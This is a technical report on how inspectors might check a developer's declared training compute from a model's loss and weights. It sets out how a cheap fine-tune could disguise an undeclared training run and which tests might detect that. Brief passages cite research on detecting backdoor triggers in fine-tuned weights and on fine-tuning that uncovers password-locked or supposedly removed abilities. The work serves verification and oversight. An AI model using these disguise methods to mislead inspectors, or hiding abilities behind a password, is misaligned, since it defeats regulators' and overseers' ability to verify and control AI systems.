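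The developer in the running example would have to give the inspector a record of a 15-trillion-token run. If the other 15 trillion tokens came afterwards, the model should have memorized the text from the supposed end of the run less well than a model that really stopped there. Nobody has tested this use of the method, and it would fail if the undeclared text were spread evenly through the run. The inspector also needs at least part of the training record. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose just the order in which its Wikipedia articles appeared in training.

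### How post-training changes the loss

Developers train instruct models to write helpful answers, which makes them worse at continuing an ordinary web page. In Altaf's Qwen3-0.6B example, post-training raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.02, without any attempt by the developer to deceive. The developer reports 36 trillion training tokens for this model, but with that rise in loss, the Chinchilla formula would estimate 1.6 billion, about 22,000 times too low.

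Most of the Pythia fine-tunes that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested kept a clear trace of their training order. The three with the weakest traces had pretraining losses of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models. Relative losses on individual passages may therefore survive fine-tuning better than the average loss does, which is a good reason to keep the loss on each passage as well as the average.

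The updates from preference tuning and reinforcement learning are small, but they can have a disproportionately large effect on loss. An increase of only 0.015 in web-text loss would halve the inferred token count in the running example.

An inspector could try to reverse the rise in loss by training the model briefly on web text. If post-training has mainly changed the model's style and left its knowledge intact, the loss should fall quickly. Shrinking the intruder dimensions in Shuttleworth and colleagues' LoRA model undid a third of such a rise without retraining, but for Qwen3-0.6B, the training on web text would have to remove almost 99 percent of the rise to bring the estimate within a factor of two. The extra training could also lower the loss too far by teaching the model something new about the type of text in the test, so the inspector would have to train the reference models the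 same way and compare the results.

It is much simpler to measure the base checkpoint, if the developer will supply it and the inspector has reason to trust it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for agreed limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform common safety standards. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

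Pachocki also published OpenAI's own average losses on a private sample of the company's code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the series of 13 models for the evaluation group METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

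This acceleration makes it harder to infer compute from loss. At the recent rate, the loss of OpenAI's models falls by 0.015 in about five weeks, the same drop the Chinchilla formula predicts from doubling the training tokens in the running example. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of text. The published losses also don't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods or data. To the extent that methods improved, a curve fitted to last year's models will overestimate the compute used to train this year's.

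Others questioned the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) supports publishing perplexity but points out that tokenizers and training data differ between companies. Even OpenAI's own series may be inconsistent, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, which would exaggerate progress on a code test. Ivanov found that switching between code and web text made little difference to his results.

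Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in response. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, for example, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. Second, developers can change the loss by adjusting the training setup or the evaluation format. Third, a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

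Ivanov's data support the point about reinforcement learning. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most.

Base-model loss does not reflect later training, which is partly an advantage for an inspector trying to estimate pretraining compute rather than capability. However, the European and Californian rules both count reinforcement learning towards the total, so even a perfect estimate from base-model loss could omit a large part of the legally relevant compute. Kaplan's warning that developers can manipulate the loss figure also applies here. Companies now have a strong incentive to report a low loss, but a cap would reward a high one,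 as a compute threshold already does.

### Why low loss is stronger evidence than high loss

Raising a model's loss is much easier than lowering it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. To lower its loss on text written after the developer submitted the model, the model has to predict language better, which requires real learning.

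An inspector can use this by looking for the lowest loss the model can reach under simple corrections. One correction divides all the raw scores by a constant, chosen to minimize loss on separate text. This reduces overconfidence without changing which token is ranked most likely. Another limits how much any single token can add to the average, which would deal with the missing Z. The inspector has to apply the same corrections to the reference models. If the corrected loss is still high, the model may have had little training, or the loss may have risen for some other reason, as it did in Qwen3-0.6B.

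A low loss shows that a model has learned a lot, but not that its developer used a lot of compute. Better data, better methods and distillation can each achieve the same loss with less compute. A low loss is strong evidence of undeclared compute only if nobody could plausibly have reached it with the declared amount, which depends on how much the developer understated. If a developer trained on 30 trillion tokens and declared 3 trillion, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss 0.063 (3.3 percent) lower than 3 trillion tokens would give. Comparison with reference models trained with the best current methods might show that such a declaration is false. If the developer declared 15 trillion, the gap is only 0.8 percent, which modestly better training data could explain.

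The developer in the running example also needs to raise the loss by only 0.015, and raising loss is easier than lowering it. A measured loss that matches the declared 15 trillion tokens therefore does little to confirm the declaration.

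## What it costs to shift a signature

Fine-tuning a model to halve the inferred number of training tokens takes little computation, and the amount is easy to calculate. The fine-tuning may also weaken some of the model's abilities. Nobody has measured this loss for a fine-tune meant to shift a signature, so the evidence has to come from fine-tunes done for other purposes and from studies of how fragile long training makes a model.

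### The compute bill

Fine-tuning, like pretraining, takes about 6 × N × D operations, where D is now the number of fine-tuning tokens. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example on 10 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The table compares this with a smaller and a larger fine-tune. Its last column assumes an Nvidia H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

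| Fine-tuning tokens | FLOP | Share of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run (%) | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.007 | 290 |
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.07 | 2,900 |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 0.7 | 29,000 |

All three are light fine-tunes. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the middle one costs about $7,300. The 30-trillion-token run the developer wants to hide would have cost about $22 million.

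Each of the training methods below changes the compute needed for fine-tuning by less than a factor of three. LoRA saves about a third, because the backward pass doesn't have to calculate gradients for the frozen weights. Simulated rounding of the weights adds almost no arithmetic, since the program rounds each weight once per batch but uses it for every token in the batch. A teacher model adds a forward pass for each token, which takes 2 operations per parameter (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*). A teacher of the same size therefore raises the compute for the 10-billion-token fine-tune by a third, to 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and a dense teacher with 400 billion parameters nearly triples it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) doubles the compute. Every failed attempt also adds to the developer's total.

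Few monitoring schemes would cover a fine-tune of this size. The proposed treaty has the lowest limit, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, which the 70-billion-parameter model reaches after 24 billion fine-tuning tokens, or after 12 billion with SAM. The European and Californian rules only add fine-tuning compute to the total, and 10 billion tokens would raise the total for the 30-trillion-token model by 0.03 percent. Sixteen H100s could finish the fine-tune in about eight days if the training state fits in their memory, and Rahman puts a site of that size below any proposed registration requirement. A monitor able to detect the fine-tune should already have detected the main run, which is 3,000 times larger.

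### What ordinary fine-tuning takes away

Training a network on something new often damages its earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a severe recent case, in which Qwen3-14B was trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Full fine-tuning cut the model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 45.8 to 22.2 percent, even though the training was in maths. A LoRA run on a model of the same size scored 46.7 percent, a change within the noise.

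Low-rank fine-tuning usually does less damage, but still does some. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to write programs in a specialist algebra language by training 0.5 percent of its parameters. The model's scores fell from 76.5 to 73.9 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 92.0 to 90.5 percent on school maths, and from 63.4 to 62.8 percent on a coding test. Only the MMLU fall means much, because that exam had 9,183 questions, while the other two falls amount to three maths problems and one coding problem.

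LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT was trained on several language tasks in turn and lost 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning, compared with 0.6 with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5 percent compared with 64.5. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five related methods and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), however, a rank-8 LoRA lost more on two coding benchmarks than full fine-tuning did.

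Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning depend on the learning rate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B at many learning rates and plotted what each run learned against what it forgot. For any LoRA checkpoint, they could find a full fine-tune that learned at least as much and forgot less, provided it used the same optimizer as pretraining. LoRA looked better only when they compared each method at the learning rate at which it learned most. Rofin and colleagues also found that smaller steps cause less forgetting, in four 1-billion-parameter models that they trained to equal fine-tuning loss. Their explanation is that doubling the step size roughly doubles the drift in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the progress on the new task.

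A developer trying to disguise a model would search for the mildest settings that work, so the best results in these studies matter more to an inspector than the typical ones. Those results suggest that a careful fine-tune can reduce a model's ability very little. Mild settings also keep the update small, which partly protects signatures based on singular values but does little to protect those based on quantization or loss.

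### Catastrophic overtraining

A heavily trained model might be harder to alter without damaging it. If so, the developers with the most compute to hide would also do the most damage to their models by hiding it. The main evidence is *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025). They took public checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions or to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that did best on the new task. They then tested the fine-tuned models on that task and on ten general benchmarks.

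The base models kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned ones did not. After instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, the OLMo-1B checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on several general benchmarks. Its performance was roughly that of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. With image training, the new skill kept improving with more pretraining, but the longer-trained checkpoints lost more on the general benchmarks.

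As in the Pythia data behind the quantization law, later checkpoints had been trained on more tokens and also had a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, the team trained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They first added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to each layer's weights at initialization so every model received the same disturbance. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text.

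Longer training therefore improved the models but also made them more sensitive to noise. At first the improvement was larger, so perplexity after adding noise fell. Past a certain number of tokens, the added sensitivity outweighed the improvement and perplexity rose again. With stronger noise, the rise began after fewer tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped curve. Choosing the best rate for each model helped on some tasks, but after fine-tuning on four of the datasets, including maths and code, the longest-trained models were still worse at predicting web text.

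The team also proved that this happens in a simple network, the product of two d × d matrices that learns to copy a target matrix. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the target's singular values one at a time, strongest first. Learning the nth value, σₙ, lowers the loss by σₙ². Now add noise with standard deviation γ to every entry of both matrices. Each matrix amplifies the noise in the other, so a newly learned value also raises the expected loss by at least 2dγ²σₙ. Together:

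change in noisy loss ≥ σₙ × (2dγ² − σₙ)

If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, the break-even strength is 2. Learning a value of 3 can lower the noisy loss by up to 3, but learning a value of 1 raises it by at least 1. Because the strongest values are learned first, every value learned after the break-even point raises the noisy loss.

Fine-tuning works similarly in this network. Suppose the new task needs a singular value at strength τ instead of σ. Learning that value in pretraining reduced the loss on the original task by σ², and fine-tuning then raises it by about (τ − σ)². If τ is more than twice σ, the network would have done better on the original task without learning the value at all. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays the turning point, but the network then learns the new task less well. A real language model doesn't learn independent features in a fixed order, so the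 proof shows how overtraining can arise but not when it does.

### Whether heavily trained models lose most

The model in the running example has probably not been trained long enough to decline in this way. OLMo-1B got worse after about 2,500 tokens per parameter. At 7 billion parameters, Springer and colleagues saw no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. That is about the same ratio as in the running example, with 30 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity could still be growing at that ratio, but too slowly to cancel the gains from longer training.

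Other studies confirm that sensitivity grows with pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on school maths. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on code, which raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5. In models trained with SAM, the pretraining loss rose by only about 0.1 for the same progress on code.

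Much of this fragility seems to come from learning-rate decay, as it does with quantization damage. In SmolLM3, Rofin and colleagues found a sudden increase in forgetting exactly where the learning rate began to fall. They don't claim to have proven that the decay caused it, since the evidence is correlational. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested this by training without decay. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on 2 trillion tokens had a pretraining loss 0.048 higher than the best model with decay, yet scored 0.7 points higher on average after fine-tuning.

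The damage also depends on how a developer fine-tunes. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with some pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data, and separately with a gradual change from pretraining to fine-tuning. Both methods reduced the extra damage in longer-trained checkpoints.

The strongest apparent counterevidence comes from Roberts and colleagues, who found that heavily trained models still performed better after fine-tuning. They compared models of up to 901 million parameters with equal pretraining compute, and gave smaller models more attempts at each question so that every model also had the same compute for answering. On science questions, the best heavily trained model found a correct answer 66.8 percent of the time, against 57.6 percent for the best conventionally trained one. The first had 84 million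 parameters and, based on the compute budget, about 600 training tokens per parameter. The second had 347 million parameters and about 35 tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning did, however, slightly lower the best ratio of training tokens to parameters.

This result doesn't contradict the overtraining study, because it tests something different. The small model got about 12 attempts at each question and the larger one about three, which could explain much of the small model's lead. The developer in the running example has already fixed the model's size and wants to know whether the second 15 trillion tokens are still worth having after a fine-tune. Borodin and colleagues ran a test closer to the developer's case. They gave 1-billion-parameter models 20 billion more tokens, including maths, after pretraining runs of 20 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Models pretrained for longer ended with better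 maths scores, even at 4,000 tokens per parameter, although more maths in the mixture usually lowered scores on language tasks. The extra training also started from the low learning rate at which pretraining had ended, a mild setting that limits forgetting.

Heavy training seems to make a model easier to damage with careless fine-tuning, though a careful developer can avoid most of the harm. An inspector therefore shouldn't count on a developer having to damage a heavily trained model much to disguise its signature.

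### The missing cost curve

A direct experiment would plot the shift in inferred token count against the ability lost in producing it. It would need pairs of models with the same size and recipe, one trained on twice as many tokens as the other. The experimenters would fine-tune the longer-trained model in many ways, some aimed at a particular signature and some ordinary, using 0.01 to 1 percent of its pretraining compute. The ordinary fine-tunes would be controls, showing how far a signature moves and how much ability is lost when nobody is trying to move it. Random updates like those that ruined Qwen3-0.6B's maths would mark the worst case.

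The shorter-trained model in each pair makes it possible to say whether a disguise is worthwhile:

retained advantage = (disguised score − shorter-trained score) ÷ (undisguised score − shorter-trained score)

Here the disguised and undisguised scores are both for the longer-trained model. A value of 1 means the disguise did not lower the model's score. A value of 0 means the disguised model scores no better than one whose training stopped halfway. All the models should have the same ordinary post-training before the comparison, since a weaker base model can end up better after post-training.

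A small version of this experiment would take little compute. Training two 1-billion-parameter models with 214 and 429 tokens per parameter, the declared and true ratios in the running example, would take 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a single 10-billion-token fine-tune of the 70-billion-parameter model. Measuring small differences in ability is harder. Sampling error alone is about 0.45 points on a 9,183-question exam like the one above, and doubling the training tokens may raise the score by little more than that. The experiment would therefore need many questions, repeated training runs and several model sizes.

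It would also give only an upper limit on the effort needed to disguise a signature, because someone might later find an easier method. One low-effort success would show that a signature is easy to disguise, but some doubt would remain about whether it is hard to disguise, however many high-effort attempts had failed.

### What can be bounded without it

By the Chinchilla formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion lowers its loss by only 0.015. If disguising the extra training does real harm equivalent to a larger rise in loss, the developer loses all the benefit of that training. This limit is small compared with the rises of 0.1 to 0.5 in the small models fine-tuned on code.

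The budget applies only to real harm, however, and a higher loss on plain text may not be harmful. Post-training made Qwen3-0.6B worse at predicting plain text but better at maths, and the model trained without learning-rate decay had a higher loss but was more useful after fine-tuning. A large shift in the loss signature can therefore do no harm or even come with an improvement. The second example depended on a choice made during pretraining, though, and a light fine-tune may not be able to reproduce its effect.

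For quantization damage, the closest we have to a point on the missing curve is the late SAM training of OLMo 2 1B, which made the model more robust to 4-bit rounding with almost no loss of benchmark score. Watts and colleagues found that the model also forgot 22 to 35 percent less than the standard version when later fine-tuned on two maths datasets and one instruction dataset, but not on a music dataset. This suggests that lower quantization damage may come with a more adaptable model instead of a weaker one. The main drawback was the compute required. The same share of the 30-trillion-token run, about 2.5 percent, would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the treaty's proposed limit for fine-tuning.

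Mirsky's inequality gives the size of the smallest weight update that could produce a given change in the singular values. It doesn't give a minimum for the harm to the model, because that depends on the update's direction as well as its size. Curvature doesn't reliably predict the harm either. Springer and colleagues found that larger changes to their small models did much more harm than the curvature-based estimate, whereas in Watts and colleagues' fine-tuning runs the estimate was usually too high.

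### What the price means for an inspector

If a developer can shift a signature with little compute and little loss of ability, a low reading is not evidence that a developer with a reason to cheat has been honest. An honest model trained on 15 trillion tokens and a disguised one trained on 30 trillion would give the same reading. A high reading would still count against the declaration, since hardly anyone would want a model to look more heavily trained than it is. The compute for a disguise costs only a few thousand dollars, so only a loss of ability could deter a developer from using one.

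A shift that removes much of the capability gained from the extra training works partly in the inspector's favour, even when it succeeds. The European rule uses compute as a stand-in for capability, and the released model would be closer in capability to the one the developer declared. The developer would still have broken the notification rule by hiding the run, but the public would face less of the risk the rule is meant to address.

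This holds only if the altered model is the one that people use. A developer could hand over the damaged copy and keep the original for its own products, which would then lose no ability. It might also repair the released model with a little more training after the inspection. The inspector therefore has to check that the weights in use match the ones it examined, and check again after each update.

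## Detecting a fine-tune meant to disguise training history

A fine-tune meant to disguise training history may still leave traces, even if it costs only a few thousand dollars. The tests an inspector can run depend on what the developer hands over. With the base checkpoint, the final weights and the training recipe, the inspector can repeat the declared fine-tune and compare the results. With only the two sets of weights, the inspector can study the difference between them. Neither test is possible with the final weights alone. Nobody has tried these tests on a model that a developer had fine-tuned to look less trained, so the evidence comes from work with other aims.

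| What the inspector holds | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base, final weights, recipe | Repeat the declared fine-tune | One released stage reproduced; using this to catch a disguise is a proposal |
| Base, final weights | Compare the update with ordinary ones | Tested on ordinary fine-tunes |
| Base, final weights | Work out what data produced the update | Tested on very small fine-tunes |
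| Final weights | Test descent from known models | Tested on many released models |
| Final weights | Look for weights clustered around a rounding grid | Proposal; clusters found in one image model |
| Final weights | Retrain briefly and measure again | Proposal |

### Repeating the declared fine-tune

Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published the starting checkpoint, the settings and the 378,301 preference pairs. The two runs used different random data orders, and each took 8.6 hours on two H100s. Both produced models very close to the released one, including in leverage, the effect of an update on the outputs relative to that of a random change of the same size.

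| | Released model | First re-run | Second re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | 0.000852 | 0.000859 | 0.000855 |
| Leverage | 1,452 | 1,447 | 1,504 |
| Weights unchanged in bf16 (%) | 47.9 | 47.8 | 47.9 |

The comparison has to use summary statistics like these because honest repeats of a fine-tune do not end at the same weights. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) lists the distances between several fine-tunes of one model, four of which apparently differ only in their random seed. Those four are 6.6 to 6.8 apart, while the only one of them whose distance from the base model is listed moved just 6.3. An inspector comparing weights one by one would have found a large mismatch between honest runs.

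Shiromani also ran altered versions of the recipe, each with three random orders, for 600 to 800 of the recipe's 2,955 steps, and compared their leverage with the full recipe's at equal displacement.

| Change to the recipe | How many times lower leverage was |
|---|---|
| Usual DPO loss instead of a length-normalised one | 5.5–7.3 |
| Different preference data | 1.8 |
| Both of these changes | 3.8–4.6 |
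| Constant learning rate | 1.1–1.2 |
| Constant learning rate and batches of 8 instead of 128 | 4.1–5.4 |
| Context of 768 tokens instead of 2,048 | 1.0 |

An inspector would easily have noticed a false declaration about the loss or the batch size, and probably one about the data, but not one about the context length. Displacement alone would have been much less useful, because after 600 steps the versions with a different loss, different data or a shorter context had all moved by 0.00051 to 0.00056.

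A re-run could also expose an undeclared extra stage. If the extra update is perpendicular to the declared one, their displacements d₁ and d₂ combine to a total of √(d₁² + d₂²). With a declared displacement of 0.00085, an extra stage of only 0.00012 would raise the total by 1 percent, slightly more than the largest gap between the re-runs and the released model. But a supervised stage with a displacement of 0.15 could hide an extra one of about 0.02 within the same margin. Quantization-aware training may need a displacement of only about 0.003 to change the rounded weights considerably, which would raise the supervised stage's total by 0.02 percent. The inspector should ask for the checkpoint after every declared stage and repeat each stage separately, so that a large declared update can't hide a small undeclared one.

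This evidence comes from only two repeats of one DPO stage of a 1-billion-parameter model, too few to show how much honest runs vary. Nobody has shown that a long supervised stage of a 70-billion-parameter model is equally reproducible. The inspector would also need the developer's data, and each repeat costs about as much as the original fine-tune, or roughly $7,300 for the 10-billion-token example in the previous section.

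### What the update shows without a recipe

Without a recipe, the inspector can still measure how large the update is, how concentrated it is in a few directions, and how it is spread over the layers. For example, if a developer declares ordinary instruction tuning but the update is confined to a handful of matrices, the developer should be able to explain why. But to judge whether a measurement is unusual, the inspector must compare it with measurements from ordinary fine-tunes.

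*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to look for a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave. The method calculates a statistic for each token from the difference between the suspect model and a trusted reference, standardises it against a population of clean fine-tunes, and picks the most extreme token. This can identify part of the phrase from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens without running the model. It works less well against an attacker who knows the statistic.

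A fine-tune meant to hide training compute has no hidden phrase, and the general shape of its update may not be enough to identify it. In Altaf's Qwen runs, described earlier, instruction data, Wikipedia articles and Python code gave updates of nearly the same shape. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the three differed more clearly, with stable ranks of 2.5, 2.0 and 3.4 percent of the maximum, and repeating a run with another seed changed the result by at most 0.03 points. But instruction tuning fell between the other two, so an inspector could not conclude from a stable rank of 2.5 percent that the developer had trained on instructions, let alone why.

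The directions of an update carry more information about the data. Altaf took the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's update and measured how much they overlapped between runs, on a scale where identical sets score 1.

| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seeds | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
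| Random directions | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |

An inspector could fine-tune the base model on several kinds of data and see which update overlaps most with the developer's. However, the gap in overlap is narrow for Qwen, and the method is better at identifying the data than the purpose of the fine-tuning. A DPO run with real preferences had an overlap of 0.28 with a second such run and 0.27 with a run in which Altaf had swapped half the labels, so the update hardly depended on whether there was a preference to learn.

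Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, go further and search for text that could have produced an update. Training moves the weights along the gradients of the loss on the training text, so the combined gradients of the right texts should point roughly from the base model to the fine-tuned one. The method has three steps:

1. Take a large public collection of text and, for classification tasks, let the fine-tuned model label it.
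2. Calculate the gradient for each text, at the base model and at several points on the straight line to the fine-tuned one.
3. Add texts one at a time, choosing each so that the summed gradient points as closely as possible along the update.

For a news classifier built on GPT-2, training the base on 1,000 texts chosen this way gave 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for random texts and 88 percent for the real data. For Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on web documents, perplexity was 2.3 with the chosen texts, 3.3 with random ones and 2.0 with the real data. The method assumes the inspector has the base model and knows the optimizer, though in one test it beat random selection even when the optimizers didn't match.

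The chosen texts had nearly the right training effect, but in the Llama test they were hardly more similar to the real data than random texts. An inspector should therefore treat them as a substitute for the training data, not as evidence of what it contained. The fine-tunes were also tiny. Each used 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens, so a 10-billion-token fine-tune would be at least 15,000 times larger.

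Other methods compare what the two models do. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the base model's raw score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's, then ranks the tokens that fine-tuning favoured most. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looks for similar traces in the numbers that pass between layers, and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a model to describe what an update taught. All three could help check whether the fine-tuning data covered the topic the developer declared. But if the developer used ordinary web text and changed only the training objective, for example by simulating rounding, a search for the topic would find nothing suspicious.

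A control run might deal with this, although nobody has tried it. The inspector would fine-tune the base on the declared or recovered data with an ordinary loss until the weights had moved as far from the base as the developer's did, then measure the signatures again. If quantization damage were 30 percent lower in the submitted model than in the base, but unchanged in the control, the data and the size of the update would not explain the drop. The inspector could then ask the developer what else happened during training.

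### Descent from known models

When only the final weights are available, tests for shared ancestry are the most reliable. If the submitted model descends from a published model whose developer reports 30 trillion training tokens, a declaration of 15 trillion must be wrong.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models are related by comparing the order of their neurons. Before training, a network's neurons are interchangeable, and the usual optimizers treat them alike. If two models are unrelated, neuron 17 in one is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in the other than to resemble any other neuron there. The test pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then checks whether the paired neurons have matching positions. Under these assumptions, it gives the exact probability that unrelated models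 would match this well by chance, whatever data they were trained on.

A test for shared ancestry correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, or 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training, so ordinary light fine-tuning should not come close to hiding a model's ancestry.

Shuffling the neurons defeats this version of the test. A second version, which first matches neurons by how they respond to the same inputs, still identified related models after shuffling, and even after Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues retrained whole layers from scratch. It no longer gives exact probabilities, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true probabilities would be. They also used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into Llama 3.2 3B. This matters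 for compute estimates because a model cut down from a larger one benefits from training that its parameter count does not reflect.

Thakur and Khoury's test is symmetric in the two models, so it shows shared ancestry but not which model came from the other. Among public models with the Llama 2 architecture, it correctly distinguished three descendants from seven independently trained models. With n independent models for comparison, the smallest false-alarm probability it can give is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 1 percent would require 99 independent models of the same dimensions, and few frontier models have even one such counterpart.

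If the inspector can't examine the weights, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a weaker test based on predictions. The test compares the next tokens that the suspect model and its possible parent predict after random prompts, and checks whether the two agree more often than the suspect agrees with unrelated models.

None of this helps much if the developer in the running example trained its model in secret and has released no related models. Thakur and Khoury's test also treats a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher, because the distilled model starts from fresh weights.

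### Rounding grids and brief retraining

Quantization-aware training might leave a pattern in a single set of weights, like the clusters near rounding thresholds in the image model described earlier. To check, an inspector would choose a bit width, group size and scale, calculate where each weight lies between its two nearest quantization levels, and plot the results.

The large number of weights makes even a slight cluster easy to detect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If they were spread evenly over 20 equal intervals, each interval would hold about 839,000, give or take 900. A 1 percent excess in one interval would be more than nine times that random variation. Ordinary weights are spread only roughly evenly, so the inspector should try many grids and compare each plot with those of ordinary models in the same storage format. A more obvious sign is a rounded model that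 predicts text better than the unrounded one, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

The other proposal is to use brief retraining on ordinary text, suggested earlier for loss, for every signature. If a disguise only covers up the effects of long training, a little ordinary training might uncover them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes earlier experiments with similar effects on hidden abilities. In some, a little fine-tuning brought out abilities that a model had shown only when given a password. In others, a few training steps restored abilities that developers had tried to remove.

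Loss gives the clearest reason to expect this to work. By the Chinchilla formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens after its first 15 trillion would lower its loss by about 0.000002, a ten-thousandth of the drop from doubling the data to 30 trillion. If the submitted model's loss quickly falls well below that of a 15-trillion-token reference model retrained in the same way, the advantage must come from earlier training, though the cause could be better data rather than more of it. Retraining on a billion tokens costs about $725 at the previous section's chip price.

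Quantization damage is harder to interpret, because ordinary training can raise or lower it, as SmolLM3's post-training did. The amount of retraining also matters, and in the work on hidden behaviours the share of parameters trained was critical to a reliable result. An inspector would need to fix the text, learning rate and number of steps in advance and run the same retraining on honest reference models. A signature that does not change after retraining would be weak evidence, because the disguise may be stable or absent.

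### When the base checkpoint is false

Neither an ancestry test nor the other comparisons can show that a base checkpoint is unaltered. If the developer altered the weights before a normal instruction-tuning stage and submitted the altered weights as the base, the update from that base to the final model would look ordinary, and repeating the declared recipe would reproduce it.

Committing to checkpoints during training makes such a substitution harder. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and gives it to a third party. If the developer later replaces a checkpoint, the new file won't match the recorded hash. But the hash shows only that the file existed by the time the third party received it, so a developer who planned the disguise from the start could commit to the altered checkpoint.

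To show how a checkpoint came about, the developer has to provide a training transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and the saved checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose several checks on such a record:

- **Starting weights and data order.** The developer derives both from a hash of the dataset. This prevents it from inventing a convenient starting point, such as weights that are already trained.
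- **Memory of recent text.** A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar new text. Each checkpoint should show this effect for the data listed immediately before it.
- **Repeated segments.** The inspector reruns the training between two checkpoints and measures how far the result is from the declared weights, relative to how far that segment moved them.

These checks were tested on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Joining the beginning of one run to the end of another made the weights jump at the join, and the model had no memory of the text listed before that point. When 50 percent more text was secretly added to one segment, the memory check missed it because an inspector can't test for unknown text. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning the segment exposed the addition.

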